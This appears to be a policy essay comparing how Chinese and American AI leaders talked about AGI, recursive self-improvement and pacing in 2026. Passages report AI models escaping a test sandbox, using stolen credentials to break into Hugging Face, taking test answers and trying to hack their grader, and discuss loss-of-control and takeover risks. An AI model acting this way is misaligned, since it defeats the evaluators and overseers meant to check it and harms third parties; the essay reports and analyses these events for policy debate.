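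The next step is continual learning. Liang explains why it matters with the example of a new employee, who might take two months to get to know a company. After that, the boss can say "ask Xiao Wang to come over" and the employee knows who Xiao Wang is. An AI model has to be told who he is, what his job is, where he sits and how to approach him. Liang thinks today's models already outperform people when given complete instructions and background, but nobody can write down all the background to an ordinary job. A model that could learn for two months, as the employee does, could take the job.

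Liang says a model that can keep learning will be able to do everything people can do, including research on AI, so it will develop its own successor. He calls this a "singularity", a word that usually means a point after which machines improve too fast for people to follow, but he expects a long and gradual process with no critical point. In answer to an investor, he adds that the later stages may go faster than the earlier ones, because AI can speed up AI research.

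Liang puts robots last. They would do housework and look after the old, and he thinks AI has to get to them eventually because most human needs have nothing to do with computers. But he wants to wait until the models can do the research, since building robots by hand is hard, tedious work and the models could do most of it after the singularity. He says this order lets his staff avoid overtime.

Liang answers the second of the five questions, on recursive self-improvement, with as clear a yes as Wu gave in 2025, and he says more about what his company is doing to achieve it. He says DeepSeek's first aim for each new model is to make it useful to DeepSeek. If it helps the company's researchers, they will build the next one faster, and he considers this the quickest route to AGI. For now, the models work alongside people rather than on their own.

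He also admits that the central step, a method of continual learning that works well, is missing. Nobody has found one, and DeepSeek has promising ideas but no solution. When an investor asks how long AGI will take, he gives no date. Lee was bolder. According to the Fudan Development Institute's English summary of his views in 2026, he predicts that within two to three years AI will be able to complete 90% of human tasks. Such AI would easily meet Wu's 2025 definition of AGI, and the timeline is as short as many in Silicon Valley.

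### By-products and restraint

DeepSeek sells access to its models and runs a popular chatbot, but Liang calls both by-products of its work on AGI. He compares them to sesame seeds that the company will pick up if they are within reach, and AGI to a watermelon further on. He says DeepSeek at one point did not want to keep its chatbot users, but they refused to leave. The company has no sales staff or customer service. Liang thinks video generation is a good business, but he will not work on it because it does not make models more intelligent.

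Li (2026) summarised Liang's meeting with investors in *DeepSeek puts AGI research ahead of products and commercial growth*. The transcript is somewhat more commercial than that title suggests. Liang tells the investors that sales to businesses could reach several hundred million dollars this year, and that a billion would probably cover all the company's costs. He says that if technology stopped advancing tomorrow, selling access to the models could support a listed company. He also says that the government won't give him a cent ("政府不会给我一分钱").

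The word Liang uses most about strategy is 克制, "restraint", by which he means restraint about profit, not caution about building dangerous systems. He thinks AI might eventually account for 10% or 20% of the economy, which is too much for any company to keep for itself. In his view, a company that wants 5% of the world's GDP will lose to one that is satisfied with 1%, and that company will lose to one that wants 0.1%, until a company asks for too little to survive. He thinks OpenAI was wrong to believe it could monopolise the market. DeepSeek therefore sets its prices to recover the cost of its equipment in about ten months. The staff cheered when it cut the price of one model to a quarter of the previous price.

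This reverses the argument Wu made to investors in February 2025 about how much of the world's wages AGI might capture. The philosophy is also convenient for a company that cannot outspend its rivals. One of the investors pointed out during the meeting that recovering the cost of equipment in ten months is hardly a sacrifice. But Liang does seem to have given something up through his restraint, because he let other companies compete for the millions of users who arrived after R1.

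Open release is part of the same strategy. Liang says DeepSeek will keep releasing its models and that the strongest one will "probably" (可能) be open too. The heading in 凤凰网科技's selection and Li's summary both omit the "probably". Liang sees no advantage in keeping a model closed, because running a model cheaply is so difficult that other companies could not use his models to undercut him. He also says DeepSeek uses the same models it releases.

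### Chips and the lag behind the United States

Liang says that DeepSeek has computing power equal to about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, and that most of it arrived in the previous month or two. This is hard to reconcile with the 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips that Dario Amodei cited in January 2025. The earlier figure may have been too high, or it may have included chips that belonged to Liang's hedge fund. Liang also had a reason to stress the shortage in 2026, since he was asking for money to buy more chips. He says he would gladly spend all of that money on chips within six months, but doubts he can find enough.

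The shortage limits the size of DeepSeek's models. Liang estimates that the largest American models use about 800 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) at a time, while Chinese ones use tens of billions. Training a model as large as the American ones would take 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or 200,000 of Huawei's 950 chips, not counting chips for research. Huawei had allotted DeepSeek 16,000. Liang says four Huawei chips do the work of one Nvidia chip and arrive two years later. He expects Huawei's software problems to disappear within a year and its production problems to last about three years. In the meantime, he says, DeepSeek can buy some "noncompliant" chips (the translation in ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*), by which he probably meant chips that American rules keep out of China.

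Liang's figures for the lag are inconsistent. In one answer he puts China 12 months behind the United States, then 12 to 18, then 6 to 12, and finally says that, put simply, China is two years behind with a twentieth of the computing power. He would like to cut the lag to six or even three months. Elsewhere he says that China could match foreign models within a year or two, or perhaps in 2026, though this would not be AGI. 凤凰网科技 gave only the 12-to-18-month figure in its summary.

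He may have had different comparisons in mind. He argues that only models of equal cost should be compared, as people compare cars in the same price range. By that measure China could be close while still being far behind the largest American models. The ratio of one to twenty falls within Lin's January estimate of ten to a hundred times, so the two men at least roughly agree about the hardware.

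Liang goes further than Lin and attributes every difference between the two countries to computing power, including differences in talent. He says the clever people who stayed in China are as good as those who left but get to run fewer experiments. Yao had also blamed a reluctance to take risks, and Liang's own remarks partly support this. When an investor asks how many researchers and chips continual learning should get, Liang answers that this kind of research needs ideas and hardly any chips. If so, the chip shortage can't be what stops Chinese laboratories from solving the problem he considers most important. Yao's explanation, that few people in China want to work on something that may be impossible, fits better. DeepSeek would then be an exception, since Liang lets his staff spend about half their time on whatever interests them.

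### What Liang did not mention

In the transcript, Liang doesn't discuss loss of control, alignment or the testing of dangerous capabilities, and none of the investors asks about them. ChinaTalk also noticed that the dangers of AGI never came up in four hours. The biggest risk Liang names is that his staff might leave. He mentions hallucination, when a model generates false information, but treats it as a product problem that better training can reduce.

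This "no" on the third question is more significant than most because Liang had four hours and spent a good part of them describing a machine that would do everything people can do and design its own successor. One investor used the English phrase "recursive improvement", but asked only about the technical difficulties. Admittedly, the investors had come to hear about returns. DeepSeek's Chen Deli had warned publicly about mass unemployment six months earlier, but Liang did not repeat even that warning.

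His plan to release the strongest model makes the omission harder to excuse, because DeepSeek, like Alibaba, could not recall a self-improving model once others had downloaded it. Lee, who expected very capable AI soon, at least called for safety engineering, with safety mechanisms independent of the model and ways to explain what the model does.

### Eddie Wu on machine thinking

Wu returned to Alibaba Cloud's Apsara Conference on 22 September 2026, a year after he described three stages leading to superintelligence. Yicai Global's *Alibaba CEO Says Machines Could Outthink Humans 1,000-Fold* (2026) reports his claim that machines already do 99.9% of the world's physical work but less than 3% of its thinking. He expected them to eventually do 99.9% of the thinking too.

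Yicai Global quotes him as saying that the machines' share could grow "by at least tens of thousands of times". A share of 3% can only grow about 33-fold before it reaches 100%, but the numbers work if he meant the amount of machine thinking. There would now be 3 units of machine thinking for every 97 units of human thinking. If people went on thinking as much as before, machines would need almost 97,000 units to reach 99.9% of the total, which is about 32,000 times as much as today. It is unclear how anyone would measure a unit of thinking.

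The word "superintelligence" does not appear in Yicai Global's report. This is only weak evidence that Wu had dropped it, because the reporter may have left out a passage where he used it. He still described almost as large a change, in which top-level thinking would go from a luxury to a commodity and every specialised field could have millions of AI scientists and experts. A claim about the quantity of thinking is easier to connect to sales than one about its quality, because Alibaba can charge for each unit. Wu said the new era would rest on models, chips and cloud computing, and that Alibaba would build all three.

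He then presented a new chip, the Zhenwu V900, as the most powerful that China had developed, with three times the computing power of its predecessor. Alibaba planned to have more than 20 gigawatts of data centres by 2032. Chan (2026) adds in *Alibaba says it built the 'most powerful AI chip in China'* that the company also planned to train a model with five to ten trillion parameters, up from 2.4 trillion in its largest. Wu had not mentioned American export controls in his 2025 speech, and by 2026 Alibaba was advertising its own alternative to the chips that those controls kept out of China.

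Wu was as optimistic as he had been the year before. "The more powerful AI becomes, the more powerful humans become," he said, adding that people would have more time to enjoy the beauty of life. Yicai Global did not report any comment from him on how people would keep control if they did only a thousandth of the thinking.

### A long game or a race against time

Tencent had less to show than Alibaba or DeepSeek, and Yao spent part of 2026 responding to criticism that the company was slow. At a Tencent conference on 5 June, he called AI "a long-term game, with the second half of the race just starting", according to Deng (2026) in *Tencent’s AI chief dismisses lag concerns, says race a ‘long-term game’*. He compared AI to personal computers in the 1970s and said it would be a "very bleak world" if ChatGPT and Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code were the only super apps. He saw trillion-dollar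 markets still open in robots and in models that handle images and sound. This long-term view suits a company that is behind, but Yao also said that developers had to be honest about their shortcomings, which fits what he had said in January.

Gao Xi, a DeepSeek engineer, sounded more impatient at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen on 3 November. He said that in AI competition "the opponent is not other model developers but the passing time". Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Open-Sources New Inference Framework to Help AGI Arrive Faster* (2026) reports that DeepSeek had just released the software it uses to run its models for customers, so that AGI would come sooner. Gao thought that developers who found a better method should publish it at once. He expected AGI to bring medical breakthroughs and other benefits to everyone, and thought nobody would then care which firm had built it.

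Gao's view is consistent with Liang's restraint, but not with the relaxed pace Liang described to investors. Gao's view is also almost the opposite of Amodei's 2025 argument for export controls. Amodei thought a short lead could become a lasting one, in which case people would care very much which firm came first. Gao's remark makes sense only if AGI spreads quickly and does what people want wherever it is used. DeepSeek can help AGI spread by publishing its work, but Gao did not explain who would make sure it does what people want.

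Liu Dayiheng, who heads Alibaba's Qwen models, addressed the problem more directly in Wuzhen. He defended open models, saying they keep prices down, let customers protect their own data, and serve minority languages that the top companies may overlook. He also said that they can't be recalled once released and that they lack outside protection. He didn't think restricting them would solve this, and asked instead for better laws, industry standards and security infrastructure.

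## 2026: American leaders return to warnings, and how China answered

In January 2026, the same month Tang Jie warned that China might be falling further behind, Dario Amodei published a long essay on how advanced AI could go wrong. By the end of November he wanted a law that would make leading companies wait before using a new model to build the next one. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk had already backed his call for a slower pace. American leaders were warning about AI again, as they had in 2023, but Amodei now also argued that America had to stay ahead of China.

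### From limited rules to a power to block models

Amodei (2026) wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that "we are considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023", but that by 2025 politicians were thinking mostly about AI's opportunities. He attributed this to a backlash against the debate about AI risk in 2023 and 2024. In his view, some of the least sensible people had dominated that debate and demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them.

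Semafor lists the dangers he had in mind: AI seizing power for itself, autocratic states using it for repression, and individuals making biological weapons. He wanted democracies to outpace autocracies but move carefully enough to avoid a catastrophe. These aims conflict, and he tried to reconcile them in much of what he wrote later in the year.

In January he was still cautious about regulation. He wrote that rules can destroy economic value or backfire, so governments should start with limited ones and see whether the evidence supported more. He thought there was a decent chance that much stronger action would be needed, but he wanted stronger evidence of "imminent, concrete danger" first.

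On 14 May Anthropic published a paper called "2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership". In one scenario, the United States has a commanding lead in 2028. In the other, China is about level with the United States, and the result is "authoritarian AI leadership". Anthropic argued that an army could use a new model's abilities within weeks, and that a close race might discourage companies from acting responsibly. It wanted Washington to do more to keep export-controlled chips away from Chinese laboratories, but also hoped for safety talks with China. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, summarises and attacks the paper in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*.

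Three weeks later, on 4 June, Anthropic released "When AI Builds Itself", a report on recursive self-improvement, which the company thought possible within two years. *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), by five researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai, describes the report. Some of Anthropic's evidence came from within the company. By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its software, and engineers were merging about eight times as much code per quarter as in 2024.

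In June, Anthropic wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". It did not offer to stop alone, because competitors would overtake it. Well-resourced laboratories in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would need a way to check on the others. The Fudan researchers concluded that such a pause would need China, though in May Anthropic had wanted to cut Chinese laboratories off from chips.

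OpenAI was less alarmed. In a blueprint for federal law published on 2 June, it acknowledged that recursive self-improvement would be hard to govern but saw only preliminary signs of it. It argued that elected governments, rather than any one company, should decide how fast AI develops. The blueprint would have required all frontier developers to submit their models for government evaluation before release. In 2025, OpenAI had proposed only voluntary testing. But the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the evaluators could not have blocked a release, and that a developer could have gone ahead if the evaluators missed their deadline.

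Amodei went further a week later. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he wanted the government to be able to block dangerous models, and he wanted mandatory tests for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and AI that automates AI research.

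Anthropic released the models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, five days after its report on pausing. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered it to stop all foreigners, including its own foreign employees, from using them, and Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone for several weeks.

### The letter from the laboratories

In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation. They found a way onto the internet, then used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and took the answers to the test. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that Hugging Face had detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own testing. Altman had said in 2023 that testers should look for escape.

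On 28 July, employees of the main American laboratories published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They argued that companies and countries were under too much competitive pressure to slow down alone, and that nobody had the technical or legal means to slow everyone at once. They therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

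The programmer akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the list that day. It has 1,134 signatories, 267 of whom gave their employer but not their name. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes Andrew Trask's estimates of the share of each company's staff that had signed by that evening, when the totals were slightly higher. The percentages are rough because Trask took the staff numbers from LinkedIn.

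| Employer | Signatories on the saved list | Estimated share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 3.3% |
| Google | 191 | 1.9% (Google DeepMind) |
| Meta | 62 | no estimate |

Most of the other 18 worked at small companies such as Thinking Machines and Inherent. The total had grown to 1,324 by the time the programmer Simon Willison wrote about it.

Amodei was the only head of a large laboratory to sign. Altman, Hassabis and Mark Zuckerberg did not, but people just below them did: OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen; Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon; and Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. None of Meta's leaders had signed the extinction statement in 2023. Musk's company SpaceX, which now includes the AI developer xAI, was not represented.

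OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter as companies. OpenAI was more guarded, expecting a need to pace AI only "at some point in the future". But Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the day after the letter appeared, Altman said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI down.

The letter is milder than the 2023 extinction statement in that it never mentions extinction. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone, called it "softpedaling". He objected that a phrase like "emerging risks" could mean anything from today's hacking incidents to the end of humanity. Mowshowitz thought the vagueness was deliberate and worth it, because it let people who disagreed about the danger sign the same text. The letter also makes a more definite request than the 2023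 statement did, and addresses it to a named government. It therefore seems the more useful of the two, though the signatories left others to decide when to slow down, which is the hardest question.

The signatories treated competition between countries as part of the danger and did not call for America to win. Their personal comments were more divided. Dylan Moore, who works on robotics at OpenAI, wanted the United States to stay ahead and not slow down while its competitors advanced. Michael Thiessen, a software engineer at Google, wrote that China had indicated that it wanted to collaborate on safety and that the two countries should work together. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thought an agreement between the United States and China would be enough to start with.

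Anthropic also made the competitive argument. Willison notes that the company published its position on open models shortly before the letter came out. In it, Amodei warned that authoritarian governments might build models "more powerful than those built by the US" and called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, in which one company trains its model on the output of another's.

### Amodei's September and November essays

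On 12 September, Amodei (2026) called for the slowdown itself in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, giving two reasons. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. He was also alarmed by the Hugging Face break-in, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program that was grading them. Nobody was hurt, but he worried that within six to twelve months such a swarm could be able to take over the entire internet and might do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He pointed out that milder incidents had happened at other companies, including Anthropic.

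This was the concrete evidence he had found lacking in January. He also explained why he had not supported calls for a pause in 2023. Models then could not deceive people or act on their own to any serious extent, so studying them for signs of danger would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026, he wrote, there was plenty to learn from existing models, and an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk.

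His plan had three steps:

- Each leading company would let outside evaluators work inside it with the same access as employees, so that they could check whether it kept its safety promises. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. They would need government help, because some kinds of cooperation between competitors might be illegal.
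- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify that the other side was complying.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Musk wrote "Dario is right". *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Altman told his staff OpenAI was considering slowing down, and that the company had just delayed its Astra model to strengthen safeguards. Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) also lists Hassabis as a supporter. None of this committed the laboratories to much. OpenAI released Astra later that month, after the press briefing at which Greg Brockman talked about the "AGI era".

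On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposed a general pause as unworkable and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

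Anthropic adopted its own shorter wait as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model for research on making future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) adds that the wait could grow over time. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

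The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström thought this was hopelessly inadequate. He had earlier compared the AI race to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's September plan to slowing down to 50 km/h. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) corrected the 50 to 85 and repeated that the driver needed to stop.

Häggström's argument is stronger against the pledge than against the proposed law. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from dangerous capabilities. Six waits of 14 days under the pledge would add up to 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days under the law would add up to 12 to 18 months, close to the extra year or two that Amodei wanted. The true delay would probably be shorter in both cases, because researchers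 could keep working with older models during each wait.

### Staying ahead in order to slow down

In the first three paragraphs of the September essay, Amodei promised abundance, warned of losing control and objected to leaving AI "in the hands of authoritarian powers". He also predicted recursive self-improvement, so the answer is yes for four of the five questions. The essay is less explicit about the remaining one, the company's goal.

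The usual argument in 2025 was that America needed a lead to win. In 2026 Amodei argued that a lead would also give American developers time to take precautions. A developer with a rival close behind can't spare that time, or fears that it can't. If export controls keep the rival further back, the developer can use part of its lead for testing and alignment. Amodei claimed in September that a coordinated slowdown would sacrifice neither commercial advantage nor "the United States' lead in AI". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that in November Amodei argued that America's advantage was large enough to allow reasonable precautions, and that America had other ways to hold China back. Amodei backed three bills for this purpose, including one that would write tighter chip controls into law.

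The effect of Amodei's law depends heavily on the size of the American lead. Liang Wenfeng gave his investors several estimates, from six months to two years. If the lead is a year and Chinese companies keep going at full speed, four to six waits of the proposed length would produce roughly the delay Amodei wanted but use up roughly the whole lead. The lead would shrink less if Chinese companies mainly reproduce what American ones have already shown to be possible, as Yao Shunyu of Tencent suggested in January, because slower American progress would then slow them down too.

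Ding wrote his criticism in May, before the pacing essays, but most of it applies to them. He compares Anthropic's view of China to religious dogma and challenges seven of its assumptions, several of them about timing. In January 2025 Amodei expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027, and by May 2026 Anthropic's decisive year was 2028. Ding jokes that AGI is "always two years away from being two years away". He also doubts that armies could absorb new AI in weeks. He studied more than ten earlier technologies and found that they spread over decades. Electricity, for example, changed armies gradually, mostly through communications, transport and logistics.

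Ding argues that export controls look much worse if AI takes ten years or more to affect national power, because China then has time to build its own chip industry, which the controls encourage it to do. He also thinks China is slower than America at putting technology to use. Chinese businesses have adopted cloud computing at half the American rate, even though China has a giant supplier like Alibaba.

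A reader commented under Ding's article that, apart from one sentence, it dismissed the possibility of recursive self-improvement. Ding had discussed an OpenAI team, though, that built a product without writing any code by hand and for a time spent every Friday cleaning up after the AI. Still, the reader's objection looks stronger after July. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the first stage of model training at Anthropic, wrote in his comment on the letter that the models were doing more of the work every month, including designing and analysing experiments. This counts against Ding's joke about timelines, but it doesn't refute his historical account, because speeding up a laboratory's research does not by itself re-equip an army.

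Ding's most damaging point against the pacing essays is in a footnote, where he says he isn't convinced that a large American lead makes AI safer. He cites theoretical work in which adding competitors sometimes increases safety and sometimes reduces it. A simpler reason for doubt is that Anthropic's closest competitor is OpenAI, and a lead over China doesn't ease the pressure between them. Amodei's second step, an agreement among American companies, is meant to deal with this. Without it, better chip controls would give American laboratories more time, but none could use it to slow down without risking falling behind the others.

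Ding also warns that tighter controls will undermine cooperation with China on safety, which Anthropic says it wants. In November Amodei proposed both coordination with China and "holding the line on export controls". In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. He therefore thinks Washington must be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that America can't simply stop while China continues, but finds a contradiction in the September essay. He asks why anyone should assume that the United States will still control an AI powerful enough to decide who dominates the world.

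Other critics thought Amodei was conceding too much. In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) sided with President Trump, who had posted repeatedly that week about winning in AI.

### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump and formerly his "AI czar", criticized Amodei's motives. According to the Fudan researchers, Sacks accused Anthropic in June of comparing AI to nuclear weapons, while continuing to build it, to get the government to protect its position and suppress cheaper open-source competitors. Axios reports that he also called the November plan "regulatory capture", which means that an industry bends regulation to its own benefit.

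The suspicion extends beyond the administration. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that when Amodei proposed slowing the AI race, Anthropic was winning it and preparing to go public. Karpf agrees with Amodei about the dangers of commercial competition but doesn't want the industry to police itself.

Amodei had anticipated the charge in September, when he wrote that Anthropic had pushed for regulation even when people accused it of hype or regulatory capture. His proposals are a better defence. In November he wanted federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed, and he wrote that a company should remain liable for harm it causes through carelessness even if it has obeyed the law. In March 2025 OpenAI had asked for almost the reverse, with federal law overriding state rules and shielding participating companies from liability. A company looking for protection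 would be more likely to make OpenAI's request. The waiting period would also burden the company with the best model most, and Amodei's critics agree that this is often Anthropic.

Other parts of the plan fit Sacks's charge better. Audits and resident evaluators cost a small company proportionally more than a large one. Chip controls and a crackdown on distillation would hurt the Chinese companies that give away cheap alternatives to Claude, although Anthropic says it has never asked for a ban on open models. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the November essay, according to Parekh, so investors did not seem to think pacing would cost the company much. The proposals would help Anthropic in some ways and restrain it in others, which is not enough to show that Amodei made them for profit.

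### What Chinese company leaders said

No Chinese company appears among the employers on the saved list of 28 July, which includes the employers of anonymous signatories. The absence is weak evidence of what Chinese engineers think, because the organisers were collecting signatures from American laboratories for a request to the American government. Staff at DeepSeek or Alibaba would also have taken a political risk by signing.

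It is harder to establish whether Chinese executives responded in other ways. Hajdari's July article on this question, *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (2026), quotes no Chinese company leader. The Fudan researchers collected reactions to Anthropic's June report but cite only Western companies and commentators. This suggests that Chinese executives made no prominent reply, at least to the earlier appeals, though one could have replied in an interview or social media post that neither article mentions.

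Chinese executives spoke in public after Amodei's September essay, but their reported remarks did not respond to it. Ten days after the essay, Eddie Wu predicted at Alibaba's annual conference that machines would do 99.9% of the world's thinking. In November, Gao Xi of DeepSeek said the real opponent in AI was the passing of time, which is nearly the opposite of arguing for pacing. The nearest thing to a direct opinion on slowing down came in November 2025, before any of the 2026 appeals, when DeepSeek's Chen Deli said it was unrealistic while AI was so profitable.

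Visitors to the World AI Conference in Shanghai in mid-July heard franker views from unnamed people. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) found that China's leading laboratories generally treated safety as a matter of obeying the rules rather than a research priority of their own, and were largely unconcerned about loss of control. Alvin Wang Graylin, who had signed the extinction statement in 2023, reports that the laboratories defined AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work" and saw it as one of several long-term goals.

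Several of the people Graylin met also argued, against Amodei, that if America really cared about safety, it would let China have more computing power, because laboratories that are short of chips test less thoroughly. The claim is convenient for companies that want chips, and they might use extra ones to train bigger models rather than to do more testing. But it is plausible that companies short of chips cut testing first. In that case, the export controls meant to give American companies time for caution would make Chinese companies less careful.

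### Academics and officials

The fullest Chinese reply to any of the appeals is the Fudan article of 17 June, written by academics who concentrate on Anthropic's motives. The company filed confidentially for its share sale on 1 June, at a valuation of $965 billion, three days before the report on pausing. The academics argue that the report's figures, meant to show that danger was near, also advertised Anthropic's technology to investors. They add that Amodei had not signed the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause.

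That last point is weaker than it looks. The Fudan researchers leave out that Amodei signed the extinction statement two months after the pause letter. In September, he also gave a reason why he had thought a pause was premature.

Their practical objections are stronger. A company can train a model inside a private data centre while claiming to have stopped, and inspectors would find that harder to detect than a missile silo. Models also change within weeks or months, so several generations could appear while diplomats negotiated. The researchers also doubt Anthropic's standing to call for international restraint. Its two best-known limits on military use bar mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and the researchers think these mainly protect the American public. They also cite a Financial Times report that Anthropic had sent six engineers to help the National Security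 Agency design offensive cyber operations.

Much of their case would be familiar in America. They quote Sacks on Anthropic's motives. They also quote the American AI researchers Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun, who both think the company exaggerated how close AI is to improving itself.

Hajdari wrote in July that Beijing had "so far shown no sign" of wanting to slow down. Xi Jinping had opened the Shanghai conference on 17 July by urging countries to seize the "historic opportunity" of open-source AI. He also talked about keeping AI safe, and according to Paul Triolo, one of Graylin's co-authors, a leading safety researcher joked that those remarks "could have been written by me". Xi spoke before the American laboratories' letter appeared, so he can't have been replying to it.

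Graylin found that regulators below Xi mostly understood safety as control over information. He expects proposals about AI escaping human control to make no progress with them, but thinks joint work against criminals who use AI for cyberattacks or for biological and chemical weapons has a better chance. Several of the Chinese people he spoke to did suggest, without prompting, an international standard for safety evaluation modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which Altman and his co-founders had also chosen as their model in 2023. They were willing to cooperate but doubted that the United States would keep an agreement.

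## Whether the two ways of talking have converged

By the end of 2026, Dario Amodei and Liang Wenfeng both expected AI to help build its own successors. Amodei wanted a law to slow this down, while Liang had told investors it was the fastest route to AGI. Observers have given at least four answers to whether leaders in the two countries now talk alike. They disagree partly because some judge the Chinese government, some the companies' products, and some what company leaders say.

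### The view that China isn't racing

*China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, published by The Wire China in September 2025, argues that China's strategy puts long-term development first, whereas American companies are racing. It calls the idea of an escalating race between the two countries "a powerful, yet misleading narrative", attributes it to American technologists and policymakers, and reproduces part of a letter from OpenAI to the White House.

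This is mainly a claim about national strategy, and it doesn't describe all Chinese company leaders. That same month, Eddie Wu of Alibaba described his three stages leading to superintelligence. NBC News' *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* said Wu's speech could have come from Amodei or Elon Musk. Helen Toner, who had already argued that China was pursuing AGI alongside applications, told NBC that interest in it had come mostly from smaller start-ups like DeepSeek.

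Toner's colleagues at CSET give the sceptics more credit, agreeing that American companies' focus on language models distracts them from practical products and that China is spreading AI through its society faster. (Jeffrey Ding, who found that Chinese businesses were slow to adopt cloud computing, would dispute the second point.) But they deny that China has played down AGI. If they are right, China's success with applications is little evidence of whether its companies also want AGI.

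Matthew Johnson of the Jamestown Foundation disagrees with The Wire China. He argues that Beijing treats research breakthroughs and wide use as two parts of one strategy, so calling China application-first describes only half of that strategy. He cites Wu's speech as a sign that "the Party-state now views general intelligence as both attainable and necessary". But Wu was speaking for a company that sells cloud computing, so his speech is weak evidence of what the Party thinks.

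### Efficiency, adoption and robots

Kyle Chan, writing for Brookings in 2026, says Chinese AI companies are running several races of their own. They compete on efficiency because they are short of chips. Moonshot, for example, trained one of its Kimi models to store each number in only four bits, which saves memory. They also compete for users by giving models away, and Chinese models have overtaken American ones in downloads on Hugging Face. Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen.

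The third race is to put AI into physical things. ByteDance and the phone maker ZTE have released a phone with an assistant that can operate apps by itself. Chan (2026) told a committee of the US House of Representatives in April that the robot maker Unitree had made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. He said Chinese policymakers were not aiming at AGI. He also said the industry as a whole cared more about these three races than about AGI, although some companies, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, talked about AGI too.

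Chan's evidence about products is strong, but his own writing suggests that Liang and Wu are not exceptions. In his newsletter that February, he wrote that many of China's top AI leaders talk openly about pursuing AGI, "and quite frequently". Besides Liang and Wu, he quoted Zhang Peng of Zhipu, Yang Zhilin of Moonshot and Yan Junjie of MiniMax. In June, Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said his personal goal was to establish "a long-term AGI organization" in China, according to a CNBC report copied in Awesome Capital's *China may move toward U.S. path on AI as firms poach employees* (2026).

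Of the best-known Chinese developers, Baidu is the clearest holdout. Its chief executive, Robin Li, once predicted that AGI would take until at least 2034, at a time when Musk was forecasting 2026. Leaders who mention AGI are common among the companies that train the leading models, though they may still be rare in the wider industry Chan describes, which includes carmakers and robot factories.

Chan's other observations about Chinese leaders are better supported. He finds that they don't offer very short timelines and don't expect the first country to reach AGI to win everything. Kai-Fu Lee's forecast of two to three years is an exception to the first observation. In line with the second, the computer scientist Yang Qiang compared AI to the internet at the AGI-Next summit in January 2026, saying that the internet began in America before China "quickly caught up and led in consumer applications".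 No Chinese company leader appears to have argued, as Amodei has, that a temporary lead could become permanent.

### One word, two ideas

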